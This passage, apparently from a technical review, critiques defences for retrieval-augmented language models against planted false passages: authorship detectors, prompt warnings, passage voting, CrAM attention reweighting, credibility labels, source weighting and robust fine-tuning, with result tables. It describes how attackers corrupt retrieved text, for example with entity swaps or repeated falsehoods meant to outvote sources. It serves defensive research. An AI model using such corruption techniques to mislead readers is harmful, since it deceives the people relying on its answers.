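In that experiment, every machine-written passage in the detector's test came from a method designed to support a false answer, and the human-written ones came from Wikipedia. A classifier could therefore score well by recognizing machine-written text, without detecting falsehood. The researchers left out GenRead, which does not instruct the model to support a false answer and often produces accurate documents. Including it would have helped show which of the two the classifier was detecting. GenRead's documents barely lowered the readers' scores on NQ-1500, and the score for BM25 with GPT-3.5 rose by 0.13 points.

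Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, had already tested the detection of machine-written text separately from the detection of false text. They used Grover, a language model trained on news, to answer questions about CNN articles, and people labeled each answer true or false. A classifier could easily find a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article. But when it had to tell false machine-written sentences from true ones, its accuracy was 71%, even after training on labeled examples.

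They also took human-written New York Times articles and reversed some statements by adding or deleting words such as "not". A trained classifier identified the altered articles with 53% accuracy when each had two changes, and 65% when each had six or ten. They attribute this to people writing differently when they lie, whereas a language model's style stays the same whether the content is true or false.

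An authorship detector should fail on entity swaps because a swapped passage is human-written except for one name or date, which leaves almost no machine-written text to find. The detector would presumably do well on MacNoise, where only the altered passages are machine-written.

This matters much more now than it did in 2023. A Wikipedia copy from 2018 contains practically no text by modern language models, so the experimenters added nearly everything that an authorship detector correctly flags there. That is far from true on today's web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages, 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains.

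Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from July 2026. This is much lower than Visokay and colleagues' figure, although both studies sampled the same web archive and used the same open detector. Visokay and colleagues combined that detector with a second one, corrected for both detectors' errors and excluded very short pages, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages flagged. The two studies may also draw the line between light and substantial editing differently, but either figure is a problem for this defence.

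If 24% of retrieved passages are machine-written, as estimated, and 1% are planted falsehoods, all of them machine-written, then even a perfect authorship detector would flag 2,400 of every 10,000 passages, of which 100 are planted. Its precision as a detector of planted falsehoods would be about 4%. The earlier estimate of the FiD discriminator's precision at the same share of planted passages was 40%, though it misses about a third of altered passages.

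The share may well be higher among the pages a chatbot uses. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detector classified 42.7% of the references ChatGPT gave in June 2026 as AI-generated, up from 38.9% in January. These figures depend on the questions the researchers asked and the detector's accuracy, but a filter for such pages could remove about two fifths of the reader model's sources.

Many of those sources would be ordinary publications. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detector labeled 9.1% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or fully AI-generated. Some of these articles surely contain errors, as do some articles written by people.

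If machine-written pages are wrong more often than human-written ones, authorship is at least a weak clue that a passage is false. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from websites sampled over 33 months. The share of refuted claims did not rise significantly with the share of AI-written text (the correlation was −0.19, with a p-value of 0.27). This is only weak evidence against a link, because it rests on 33 monthly averages and does not compare machine-written pages with human-written ones directly. But using authorship as a sign of falsehood requires evidence of a link, which this study does not provide.

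The filter would also remove a larger share of new pages than of old ones. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Graphite, a company that samples new English-language articles, estimates that about half have been mainly AI-written since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Dropping machine-written text would therefore remove many of the pages that report a changed fact and keep older pages that are now wrong.

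### A warning in the prompt

The second defence adds a sentence to GPT-3.5's prompt, warning that a small portion of the passages may be meant to mislead it. The table gives EM on NQ-1500 with DPR and includes the vote for comparison. The undefended reader scored 37.13 without any false documents.

| False documents | No defence | Warning | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlGen | 30.07 | 32.53 | 33.33 |
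| Revise | 27.33 | 25.47 | 30.67 |
| Reit | 23.67 | 23.67 | 29.00 |

The warning helped against CtrlGen, hurt against Revise and changed nothing against Reit, the most harmful of the three. Hong and colleagues' longer instruction was similarly unreliable with the same model.

These mixed results probably overstate both the benefit and the harm of the warning. The researchers tried five wordings on a random sample of 300 questions, and the wordings' average scores across the three kinds of document ranged from 26.33 to 28.22. The mean of the five is 27.22, the same as the mean of the warning column in the table, so the warning scores seem to come from those 300 questions, whereas the undefended scores come from all 1,500. A sample of 300 has a standard error of roughly 2.4 points here, so both the gain of 2.5 and the loss of 1.9 could easily be sampling error. Averaged over the three kinds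 of document, the warning added 0.2 points.

The small effect isn't surprising, since the warning states that some passages are false but doesn't help the model find them. The Reit passages also agree with one another, so nothing marks them in particular as false.

### Splitting the passages among several readers

The third defence changes who reads what. Normally one reader receives all the passages, so a single false one can affect its only answer. The researchers instead split the passages into groups by relevance, had a reader answer from each group separately, and took the most common answer:

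final answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer from group i, and the term in the sum is 1 if that answer equals a and 0 if not. Their best configuration had five groups of ten passages. If all the false passages for a question are in one group, they can affect at most one of the five votes.

Voting beat the undefended reader by 3.3 points on CtrlGen and Revise and by 5.3 on Reit, recovering between a third and a half of the accuracy lost to the false documents. Of the two prompting and voting defences tested, only voting helped against all three. Its scores correspond to exactly 100, 92 and 87 correct answers out of 300, so they too probably come from the small sample. The gain on Reit is about twice the standard error, but the other two could be due to chance.

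The amount of text each system read may also confound the comparison. The researchers label the undefended reader as FiD with 50 passages, but its scores are identical to those they report elsewhere for GPT-3.5 with ten. If that is the real baseline, the voting system read five times as much text, which alone can raise EM, as it did for Izacard and Grave's FiD. The researchers also don't report how voting performs on a collection without false documents. A fair comparison would include that test, which would also show whether splitting the passages loses any right answers.

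Splitting could well lose answers when good evidence is scarce. On NQ-1500, the first passage with the right answer has an average rank of 8, so it often falls in the first group. On CovidNews, the average rank is 18, and for 42% of the questions no passage in the top 100 contains the answer. Several of the five readers would then have to guess or answer closed-book. The reported voting scores cover only NQ-1500.

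Five groups require five calls to the model instead of one, and the computation per question grows in proportion to the number of passages.

Votes can be hard to count when equivalent answers are worded differently. If three readers answer the vaccine question correctly with "70 percent", "70 to 75 percent" and "at least 70 percent", and two answer "50 percent", the false answer wins with two votes because the correct answers get only one each. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) names this as an obstacle to majority voting on free-form answers.

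Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, defend against corrupted passages by counting keywords. In the usual setting of their system, RobustRAG, the model answers from each of ten passages separately and may reply "I don't know". The system discards those replies and counts each keyword once per remaining answer. By default, it keeps the keywords that appear in at least a fifth of the remaining answers or at least three of them, whichever is lower. It then gives the model these keywords, without any passages, and asks for a final answer. A keyword found in only one false answer is therefore dropped if more than five passages produced an answer.

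One can sometimes prove that this design works. For a given question, Xiang and colleagues compute every set of keywords that could survive if an attacker added one passage with any content. If the model answers correctly from all of these sets, no such attack can succeed. They could guarantee a correct answer for 26 to 36% of 100 Natural Questions queries, depending on the model and the method of combining answers. Two actual attacks that had succeeded over 90% of the time on undefended systems succeeded at most 15% of the time against this design. A trained discriminator offers no comparable guarantee, since an attacker can keep rewriting a passage until the classifier fails to detect it.

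Voters must receive separate passages for voting to protect against false ones. In *VOTE-RAG*, the system described in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* (2026), every voter receives the same full set. Voting can then correct one voter's random error, but a persuasive false passage reaches all the voters and may mislead most of them in the same way.

No vote helps when most of the passages are false. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit and mainly test one false passage in ten, arguing that an attacker can't easily take over most of a search engine's top results. In Hong and colleagues' hardest setting, however, most of the answers in the passages were wrong. Their replacements were random, which might split the false votes among different answers, but an attacker would put the same false answer in every passage. A simple vote also gives a page from a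 health ministry the same weight as a page from an unknown website, so someone who can publish enough pages can outvote better sources.

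## Lowering a passage's weight by its credibility score

If a system has a credibility score for each passage, its reader can rely less on the doubtful ones. *CrAM* (Credibility-aware Attention Modification; Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this by reducing the attention the reader gives to passages with low scores. It doesn't retrain the reader, but a separate detector has to supply the scores.

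### How attention heads work

Unlike FiD, the readers in this experiment process the whole prompt as one sequence. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the head takes from each token. Every layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, so they weight the tokens differently. Llama3-8B, one of the readers, has 1,024 heads in total.

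A false passage may affect the answer through only some of the model's attention heads, so CrAM finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers and changes only those.

### Scaling the weights

CrAM first converts the scores for one question to a scale from 0 to 1:

s̄ = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Tokens outside the passages, such as the question, get s̄ = 1. In each selected head, CrAM multiplies the weight on every token by that token's s̄, then divides by the new total so that the weights add up to one again:

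new weight = old weight × s̄ / Σ (old weight × s̄)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the question is who proposed the heliocentric theory, and a selected head puts half of its attention weight on a passage that credits Carl Sagan. All tokens in a passage have the same s̄, so we can add their weights and treat the passage as a unit.

| Part of the prompt | Score | s̄ | Old weight | After multiplying | New weight |
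|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 (Copernicus) | 10 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Passage 2 (Copernicus) | 6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Passage 3 (Carl Sagan) | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Question and instructions | – | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The head now takes three quarters of its information from the passages on Copernicus and none from the one on Sagan.

The passage with the lowest score always gets a weight of zero in the selected heads, which is harsher than "lowering the weight" suggests. If three sound passages had scores of 10, 9 and 8, the one with an 8 could affect the answer only through the other heads, which process it as usual. If all the scores were equal, the formula would divide by zero, so an implementation needs a special rule for that case.

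CrAM therefore suppresses a passage even when none of the passages has been altered. The main results don't include a test of CrAM on four sound passages alone, so they don't show how many right answers the model loses this way.

### Finding the influential heads

To measure how much a head contributes to wrong answers, Deng and colleagues do the following:

1. Give the reader a question with several passages, one of them false, and record the probability P₀ of the wrong answer that the false passage supports.
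2. Change the attention in that one head, with a score of 0 for the false passage and 1 for the others, and record the new probability P₁.
3. Take P₀ − P₁ as the head's effect and average it over 100 questions.

They rank the heads by this effect and use another 100 questions to decide how many to change. Most heads have an effect close to zero.

The search takes little compute compared with training. For Llama3-8B, the estimated time is less than 43 minutes on one graphics processor if ten questions are enough to rank the heads. Varying the number of questions used for the ranking changed EM by at most four points.

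### What CrAM gains with perfect scores

The experiment used 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For each question, the reader received four Wikipedia passages and a fake news story that GPT-3.5 had written to support a wrong answer. Deng and colleagues gave every Wikipedia passage a score of 10 and every fake story a score of 1. They call this the ideal setting, and it tests how well a reader can use scores when the detector makes no mistakes.

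Each cell in the table gives EM on Natural Questions, then on TriviaQA.

| Passages and method | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Wikipedia passages only | 27.6 / 55.3 | 28.9 / 62.5 | 33.1 / 64.3 |
| Fake story added, plain RAG | 10.5 / 25.0 | 11.9 / 28.0 | 16.0 / 36.8 |
| Fake story added, scores in the prompt | 12.2 / 27.4 | 12.5 / 23.1 | 29.9 / 53.5 |
| Fake story added, CrAM | 29.1 / 52.9 | 33.6 / 59.9 | 36.9 / 64.4 |

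One fake story among five passages lowers performance by about 17 points on Natural Questions and 28 to 35 on TriviaQA. CrAM recovers nearly all of the lost points, and sometimes more than were lost. Stating the credibility scores in the prompt helps the two weaker models little and makes Llama2-13B worse on TriviaQA. Llama3-8B uses the stated scores much better, so newer models may not have the same problem.

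The table has no row for exclusion, which deletes passages with scores below a threshold. With perfect scores, exclusion would leave exactly the four Wikipedia passages, so its results would match the top row. CrAM beats that row by 1.5 to 4.7 points on Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, CrAM ties with it for Llama3-8B and scores about 2.5 points lower for the other two readers.

A model could do better with a fake story than without one, probably because the prompt for the stories asked GPT-3.5 to support the wrong answer "rather than" the right one. Many of the stories therefore name the right answer in order to deny it, and the model can find it there. When Deng and colleagues replaced the right answers in the stories with "xxx", CrAM's best result was only one point above perfect deletion, and its worst was 4.6 points below. So there is little reason to prefer weighting to deletion if the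 detector is perfect.

They also tried changing every head, which lowered EM for all three readers, and concluded that selecting heads is necessary. But if every head gives the fake story zero weight, none of its content can reach the answer, and EM should be close to what it is when the story is deleted. On Natural Questions this holds for Qwen1.5-7B (27.2, against 27.6 with deletion) and Llama2-13B (29.5 against 28.9). Llama3-8B drops to 22.4, more than ten points below deletion. The paper doesn't explain this gap, so the largest piece of evidence for selecting heads may partly reflect some other problem with that reader.

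### What remains with estimated scores

In the more realistic setting, GPT-3.5 rated each passage from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. Its prompt contained two worked examples, one with a written check of each claim before the score. The ratings had an AUROC of 80.1, so a Wikipedia passage got a higher score than a fake story in about four out of five pairs.

| Method, with GPT-3.5's scores | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
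|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 12.5 / 29.7 | 11.2 / 20.5 | 24.2 / 49.5 |
| Exclusion | 21.6 / 49.5 | 23.7 / 54.4 | 26.6 / 57.7 |
| CrAM | 23.1 / 52.1 | 25.1 / 56.2 | 30.7 / 62.2 |

With GPT-3.5's credibility scores instead of perfect ones, CrAM loses 6.0 to 8.5 points on Natural Questions but only 0.8 to 3.7 on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5 may have learned more of the facts in TriviaQA, since an earlier version scored higher on that dataset in closed-book tests.

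CrAM beats exclusion in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. On Natural Questions, for every reader, this gain is smaller than the loss from the scorer's mistakes, so a better detector would help more there than a better way of using its scores.

Each EM score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so CrAM's smaller leads over exclusion could be due to chance, though it is reassuring that all six comparisons favor CrAM. A more serious doubt is that the fake stories also name the right answer. Exclusion discards that information, while CrAM may let the language model use it. The "xxx" test used only perfect credibility scores, so it is unclear how much of CrAM's lead would remain if the fake stories didn't mention the right answer.

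The test is also easier than the one Hong and colleagues used, because all four Wikipedia passages stay intact. In a harder version, Llama3-8B received up to three fake stories that supported the same wrong answer, and CrAM still did better than the other methods on Natural Questions.

### Questions that need several passages

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested CrAM on multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. It used three datasets with 10 or 20 passages per question and added one false document to each set of passages. The reader models were Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

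With credibility scores from a language model, CrAM beat plain RAG in all nine combinations of reader and dataset. It did worse than exclusion in seven, tied in one and did better in one. For Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, plain RAG scored 19.3 EM, CrAM 33.4 and exclusion 38.6.

Exclusion's apparent win is weak evidence for deletion, because in their version the prompt also states the scores of the remaining passages. Stating the scores without deleting anything gives the same EM in six of the nine combinations and differs by at most 0.2 points in the others, so the threshold evidently removed almost nothing that mattered. The test does show that stating scores in the prompt beat changing attention, the opposite of what Deng and colleagues found.

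Score quality can't fully explain the reversal, because CrAM also did worse than stated scores in six of the nine combinations when the scores were perfect. Suppressing a document in selected attention heads may disrupt a reader model more when it has to link several facts. Jiang and colleagues, who were testing their own rival system, may also have tuned CrAM less carefully than its inventors did.

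Their own system scores smaller units. It breaks each document into short statements of the form subject, relation, object, and a language model rates the credibility of each one. The system then ranks statements by

reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

and links the best ones into a chain of evidence for the reader. This makes sense for altered text, because an entity swap can leave everything else in a passage true, and a single score for the passage penalises the true statements along with the false one. With estimated scores, the better of the system's two versions beat exclusion by 1.7 to 9.4 points. Not all of this comes from judging credibility, though. In a test with Llama3-8B on HotpotQA and perfect scores, removing the step that computes reliability still left more than half of the system's gain over plain RAG.

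### Training a reader to use labels

If a reader model doesn't make good use of credibility scores in its prompt, it can be trained to. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call this credibility-aware generation (CAG) in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. Each passage is preceded by a label (high, medium or low credibility), and the reader is trained to take it into account. The labels still have to be supplied separately, unlike in methods that train a reader to judge passages by itself.

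They made about 15,000 training examples from existing question-answering, reading and dialogue datasets:

1. Split the retrieved text into units, some of them whole documents and some single sentences.
2. Have a retriever score how well each unit matches the question, and convert the scores into the three labels.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and have it write an explanation that takes both the content and the labels into account.
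4. Replace the original answer with this explanation and train the reader to produce it.

GPT-3.5 is given the correct answer and only has to explain it, because it can't reliably use the labels to find the answer itself.

The training labels measure relevance, not truth. A reader trained on them can learn to rely less on text with a low label, but none of its training examples use the label to mark false text. Pan and colleagues tested whether this learning carries over to other reasons for distrust. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on three of their seven test sets. HotpotQA includes many irrelevant passages, EvolvingTempQA has outdated and irrelevant news, and NewsPollutedQA has three fake articles for every real one. Pan and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, which is more lenient than the usual exact match (EM).

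| Training of the reader | Labels in the test prompt? | HotpotQA | EvolvingTempQA | NewsPollutedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 28.0 | 43.3 | 17.9 |
| None | yes | 37.6 | 48.6 | 21.3 |
| Same data, without labels or explanations | yes | 37.2 | 58.9 | 38.3 |
| CAG | yes | 50.9 | 82.6 | 44.2 |

CAG scores 13 to 34 points higher than an untrained reader given the same labels. On EvolvingTempQA, a control trained without the labels and explanations scores 24 points lower than CAG, so most of the gain there depends on them. Because the control lacks both, it doesn't show how much each contributes. Writing an explanation before the answer might help a reader even if the labels carried no information.

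On NewsPollutedQA, the dataset that most resembles the altered-passage case, the control achieved about three quarters of CAG's gain. It scored slightly higher than CAG when only half of the articles were fake (48.1 against 47.3) and when two thirds were (47.7 against 46.5). Ordinary training on question answering seems to have helped this reader more than learning to use credibility labels. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so the untrained reader's score of 21.3 is no better than guessing, and almost any useful training might have raised it.

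A stronger reader could also use the labels without being trained to do so. When half the articles were fake, adding labels to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 34.0 to 60.4, above both Llama-based CAG readers. A CAG reader based on Mistral-7B scored 67.9. The claim that existing models are insensitive to credibility labels is therefore too broad.

CAG depends on accurate labels as much as CrAM does. Pan and colleagues replaced the retriever's labels with perfect ones, which mark the text that supports the answer as high and everything else as low. The Llama-2-7B version of CAG gained 13.6 points on one multi-hop dataset and 28.6 on another, but only 0.9 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. These labels partly reveal where the answer is, so even a flawless detector of false passages couldn't provide the same benefit.

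Accuracy fell in 12 of 16 comparisons when four untrained readers received credibility scores from 0 to 9 instead of three-level labels.

### Weighting whole sources

A system can also weight the votes of different sources, as Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do in RA-RAG. It estimates how reliable each source is by having the reader answer a set of fact-checking questions from each source separately. At first every source has a weight of one, and the most common answer wins. Then

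reliability = answers that match the winner / answers other than "I don't know"

weight = N × reliability − 1

where N is the number of sources. RA-RAG repeats the vote with the new weights, then updates the reliabilities, until they settle.

To answer a question, the method checks sources from most to least reliable until it has four with relevant text, then takes a weighted vote. It counts answers with the same meaning together, so different wordings don't split the vote. One example asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Of six sources, three have no answer, two give November 2018 and one gives the correct answer, November 2017, so a simple vote picks the wrong year. The estimated reliabilities are 0.26 and 0.32 for the two wrong sources and 0.89 for the right one. With N = 6, each source's weight is 6 times its reliability minus 1, so the correct answer wins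 the weighted vote by 4.34 to 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48.

In a simulation with nine sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time, simple voting performed much worse once more than four were mostly wrong, while RA-RAG still performed well. RA-RAG's estimates of source reliability start from an unweighted vote, so a group of websites that repeat the same falsehoods could win that vote and receive high weights.

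Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on the social network X, using Google News for the cross-checks. Their estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while the fact-checkers' figures were 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. The estimate for the account was the least accurate, as it posted breaking news that few other sources had covered. Hwang and colleagues expect similar difficulty with specialised topics.

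RA-RAG's main limitation for detecting altered passages is that it rates the source rather than the passage. Every passage in the original discriminator's test came from Wikipedia, so source weights could not have separated the altered passages from the rest. For the same reason, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, a false post from a hacked account benefits from the account's good reputation until the system updates its estimates.

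Source weights can also be applied before the language model receives any passages. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed reliability value for its source type and ranks documents by the result. This method is simple and easy to inspect, but it works only if a document's metadata shows that its source is unreliable.

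### When weighting beats deletion

Pan and colleagues argue against deleting low-credibility text because credibility labels can be wrong. But they compare their own trained reader with untrained readers given text with the low-credibility passages deleted, which mixes the effect of deletion with that of training. A fairer comparison is between each of their other seven readers with labels in the prompt and the same reader with the low-credibility text deleted.

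On EvolvingTempQA, all seven models scored higher with deletion than with labels. ChatGPT, for example, scored 76.9 with deletion and 67.3 with labels. On NewsPollutedQA, six of the seven scored higher with labels, and ChatGPT scored 40.8 with labels and 29.1 with deletion.

The second result may occur because deletion sometimes removes the real article, the only one with the right answer. The label is the lowest of the ratings for source, relevance and date, so a real article can get a low label, especially since the fake ones were written to fit the question and may look more relevant. On EvolvingTempQA, the competing articles are outdated or irrelevant, so the labels probably identify the articles to delete more accurately.

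Lowering a passage's weight is better than deleting it when the scorer makes many mistakes and the answer may depend on a single passage. Deletion works about as well when the scorer is accurate or several passages support the right answer, and it keeps low-scoring passages from influencing the answer.

Changing attention also requires access to the model's internals, so people who use a model only through a public interface can't use CrAM. They can state the scores in the prompt instead, which may work as well. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated credibility from how similar passages were to one another and tested both methods with three open models. On four datasets with short answers, stating the scores in the prompt beat changing attention in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, accuracy was 64.3% with scores in the prompt, 61.4% with changed attention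 and 59.7% with neither. However, the prompt version had an advantage because it asked the model several times with different sets of scores and chose the answer most similar to the others. It therefore needs several calls per question, while changing attention needs only one.

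## Training the answering model to judge its own passages

CrAM and credibility-aware generation both need another model to score the passages. *RbFT* (robust fine-tuning; Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the answering model to judge them itself. The model is trained both to label passages and to answer questions. In use it only answers, so no separate detector is needed. The joint training of FiD had a similar aim but added a classifier layer to the encoder, whereas the RbFT model writes its labels as text.

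### Practising on the worst case

A forerunner appeared the year before. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, gave an open model, Llama-2-7B, four versions of each training question. Every version contains a passage with the right answer. One version has nothing else, and each of the others adds one more passage:

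- a passage on a related subject that lacks the answer
- an irrelevant passage, retrieved for a different question
- a counterfactual passage, made by an entity swap

At each step, the method computes the answer loss for all four versions and finds the largest, L_max, and the smallest, L_min. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce

L = 2 × [L_max + 0.1 × (L_max − L_min)²] + L_cls

Each update therefore trains the reader on whichever version it currently handles worst, which is the idea behind adversarial training. The squared term discourages the reader from learning to handle only one kind of noise. L_cls is the loss of a small added layer that predicts the version from the reader's internal state. In about two thirds of the updates, the hardest version was the one with a related or counterfactual passage.

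The table gives EM on 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and a third dataset, WebQ.

| Training of the reader | True passage only | Counterfactual passage added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| True passages only | 74.0 | 65.4 |
| All four versions, ordinary training | 80.2 | 79.2 |
| Full method | 83.1 | 82.1 |
| Full method without the classifier | 82.8 | 81.2 |

A counterfactual passage lowers the score of the reader trained on true passages by 8.6 points. The drop is only about one point after either ordinary training on all four versions or the full method. Training on false passages apparently removed nearly all of the drop. The rest of the method raised scores by about three points both with and without a counterfactual passage, which is useful but doesn't make the reader more resistant to false text. Removing the classifier changed the result with a counterfactual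 passage by only 27 questions.

The test was also easy, because a true passage always accompanied the false one and the same swapping procedure produced the false passages for training and testing. The reader may have learned only to spot traces of a swap.

### Two tasks for one reader

Tu and colleagues used two small open models as readers, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. They drew 20,000 questions from the training sets of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, kept a tenth for validation, and retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question. Then they replaced each passage, with probability τ, by a defective one:

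- A noisy passage comes from further down the search results, for example below rank 50.
- An irrelevant passage is a random one from Wikipedia.
- A counterfactual passage is a rewrite. Llama-3.2-3B invents a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, then rewrites the retrieved passage to fit it.

In one task, defects detection, the reader receives the question and all five passages, and writes whether each passage helps, is possibly relevant but doesn't help, is irrelevant, or contains incorrect information. It can compare the passages with one another, which the FiD discriminator could not do. In the other task, utility extraction, it receives a damaged set of passages and has to write the correct answer.

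Training used τ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If these were equally common, about 8% of the training sets kept all five original passages and 28% kept none, so the reader was often trained to answer without any original passage.

The detection labels are rough because every original passage counts as helpful, although many retrieved passages don't contain the answer. A reader can therefore do well by learning to recognize replaced passages, and a language model's style could reveal the counterfactual ones. The rewriting prompt, unlike the MacNoise prompt, includes an instruction to keep the style similar to the original, so style is probably a weaker cue here. But the same small model wrote the false passages for both training and testing, and Tu and colleagues did not test on false passages from another source.

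To train the readers, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W (a table of numbers that the network multiplies its inputs by), the corrected matrix is

W + (64/16) × B × A

If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it contains nine million numbers. B then has 3,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 3,000 columns, so training adjusts only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. The 16 is the "rank", and the factor 64/16 scales the correction. This restriction reduces the computing resources needed for training and helps preserve the model's other abilities. Adding the correction to W after training lets the reader run as fast as before.

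### The prompting pipelines

Tu and colleagues compared RbFT with four systems. One was RobustRAG, the keyword-voting defence of Xiang and colleagues. Another was CRAG, in which a small evaluator grades the retrieved passages, though they switched off its web search. The other two have the answering model reason about its passages before it answers.

In *InstructRAG*, Wei, Chen and Meng (2024) have the answering model write a rationale, a short explanation of which documents are useful and how they lead to the answer. To make examples, they give a model a training question, its documents and the correct answer, and ask it to explain how the documents lead to that answer. These rationales can go into the prompt as worked examples or be used to fine-tune the answering model to write its own.

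With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, the prompted version scored 62.1%, compared with 56.8% for plain RAG. The fine-tuned version scored 65.7%, nine points more than ordinary fine-tuning. However, this measure counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, which favours long responses. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, the fine-tuned version's lead shrank to 4.6 points.

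It is also doubtful that the reader learns much about judging documents. Wei and colleagues had a model write one set of rationales without seeing the documents. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, a reader fine-tuned on these rationales scored 64.5, compared with 66.2 when the rationales were written with the documents and 61.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Two thirds of the gain remained even though the model writing the rationales couldn't have assessed any document, so much of the gain seems to come from writing an explanation of any kind.

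The other pipeline brings in the reader's memory explicitly. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Astute RAG*, prompt the model as follows:

1. Write a passage from memory that helps with the question, or none if nothing reliable comes to mind.
2. Put it with the retrieved passages and mark which is which.
3. Group the passages that agree, separate those that conflict and discard the irrelevant ones.
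4. Propose an answer from each group and choose the most reliable.

This needs no training and works with closed models. The next table gives accuracy on about 1,000 questions from four datasets, each with ten passages from Google Search. Both pipelines use only prompting.

| Reader | No passages | Plain RAG | InstructRAG | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.8 | 61.7 |
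| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Large (about 120B) | 51.1 | 54.7 | 56.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 40.2 | 48.3 | 45.5 | 51.3 |

When Claude's answers with and without passages disagreed and one of them was right, Astute RAG chose the right one about 80% of the time. Always trusting memory or always trusting retrieval would have been right in about half of these cases. The benefit is smallest for Mistral-Nemo, and InstructRAG makes that model worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a model that follows instructions and reasons well. All four models date from 2024, so a current one may do better.

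### What happens as more passages are false

The table gives EM averaged over 1,000 test questions from each of the three datasets. Each cell has the score for Llama-3.2-3B, then for Qwen2.5-3B. All the defective passages here are counterfactual.

| Method | τ = 0 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 1 | Seconds per question (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 26.5 / 20.8 | 26.5 / 20.8 | 26.5 / 20.8 | – |
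| Plain RAG | 43.8 / 41.8 | 32.8 / 30.4 | 9.0 / 8.9 | 0.19 |
| RobustRAG | 32.1 / 25.8 | 24.9 / 19.9 | 10.1 / 7.7 | 1.21 |
| CRAG | 39.4 / 37.0 | 30.4 / 27.5 | 13.5 / 11.4 | 0.40 |
| InstructRAG | 38.0 / 35.4 | 27.7 / 25.9 | 9.6 / 8.1 | 0.20 |
| Astute RAG | 37.6 / 35.9 | 32.2 / 29.8 | 19.6 / 15.3 | 3.42 |
| RbFT | 48.4 / 45.4 | 44.2 / 40.4 | 33.8 / 25.1 | 0.20 |

At τ = 0.4, when two of the five passages are false on average, plain RAG loses about 11 points and RbFT loses four or five. RbFT also leads throughout the plots for the other rates. It scores higher than plain RAG on undamaged sets too, so learning to be cautious did not reduce its accuracy there, whereas the first version of FiD with a discriminator did lose accuracy on undamaged sets.

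None of the four pipelines beats plain RAG at τ = 0.4, and all of them do worse when nothing is false. But they were compared with a trained reader, and run on readers that suit them badly. Astute RAG helped Claude by six points but hurts these 3B models by about the same amount on undamaged sets. InstructRAG's reader may not have written proper rationales in this test, because the system is almost as fast as plain RAG, and a rationale of several sentences should take much longer to write than a short answer.

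Astute RAG took almost 18 times as long as plain RAG. Wang and colleagues had put its overhead at under 5%, but they counted tokens and model calls, and most of the tokens are in the passages any RAG system has to read. Writing out the groups and comparisons is slower than reading, so the two results need not conflict.

RbFT trains on questions from the same datasets it is tested on, so its gains include whatever ordinary fine-tuning would have achieved, which can be a lot. In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) raised Llama-3-8B's average EM from 34.8 to 49.2 just by training it to answer from the top-ranked passage. Tu and colleagues report no such baseline.

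### What the labelling practice adds

In their ablation, they trained the reader on each task alone. Because a reader trained only to label passages gets worse at answering questions, they also trained the detection-only version on some ordinary question answering with the original passages. The defective passages in the last two columns are again counterfactual.

| Training | τ = 0 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 1 |
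|---|---|---|---|
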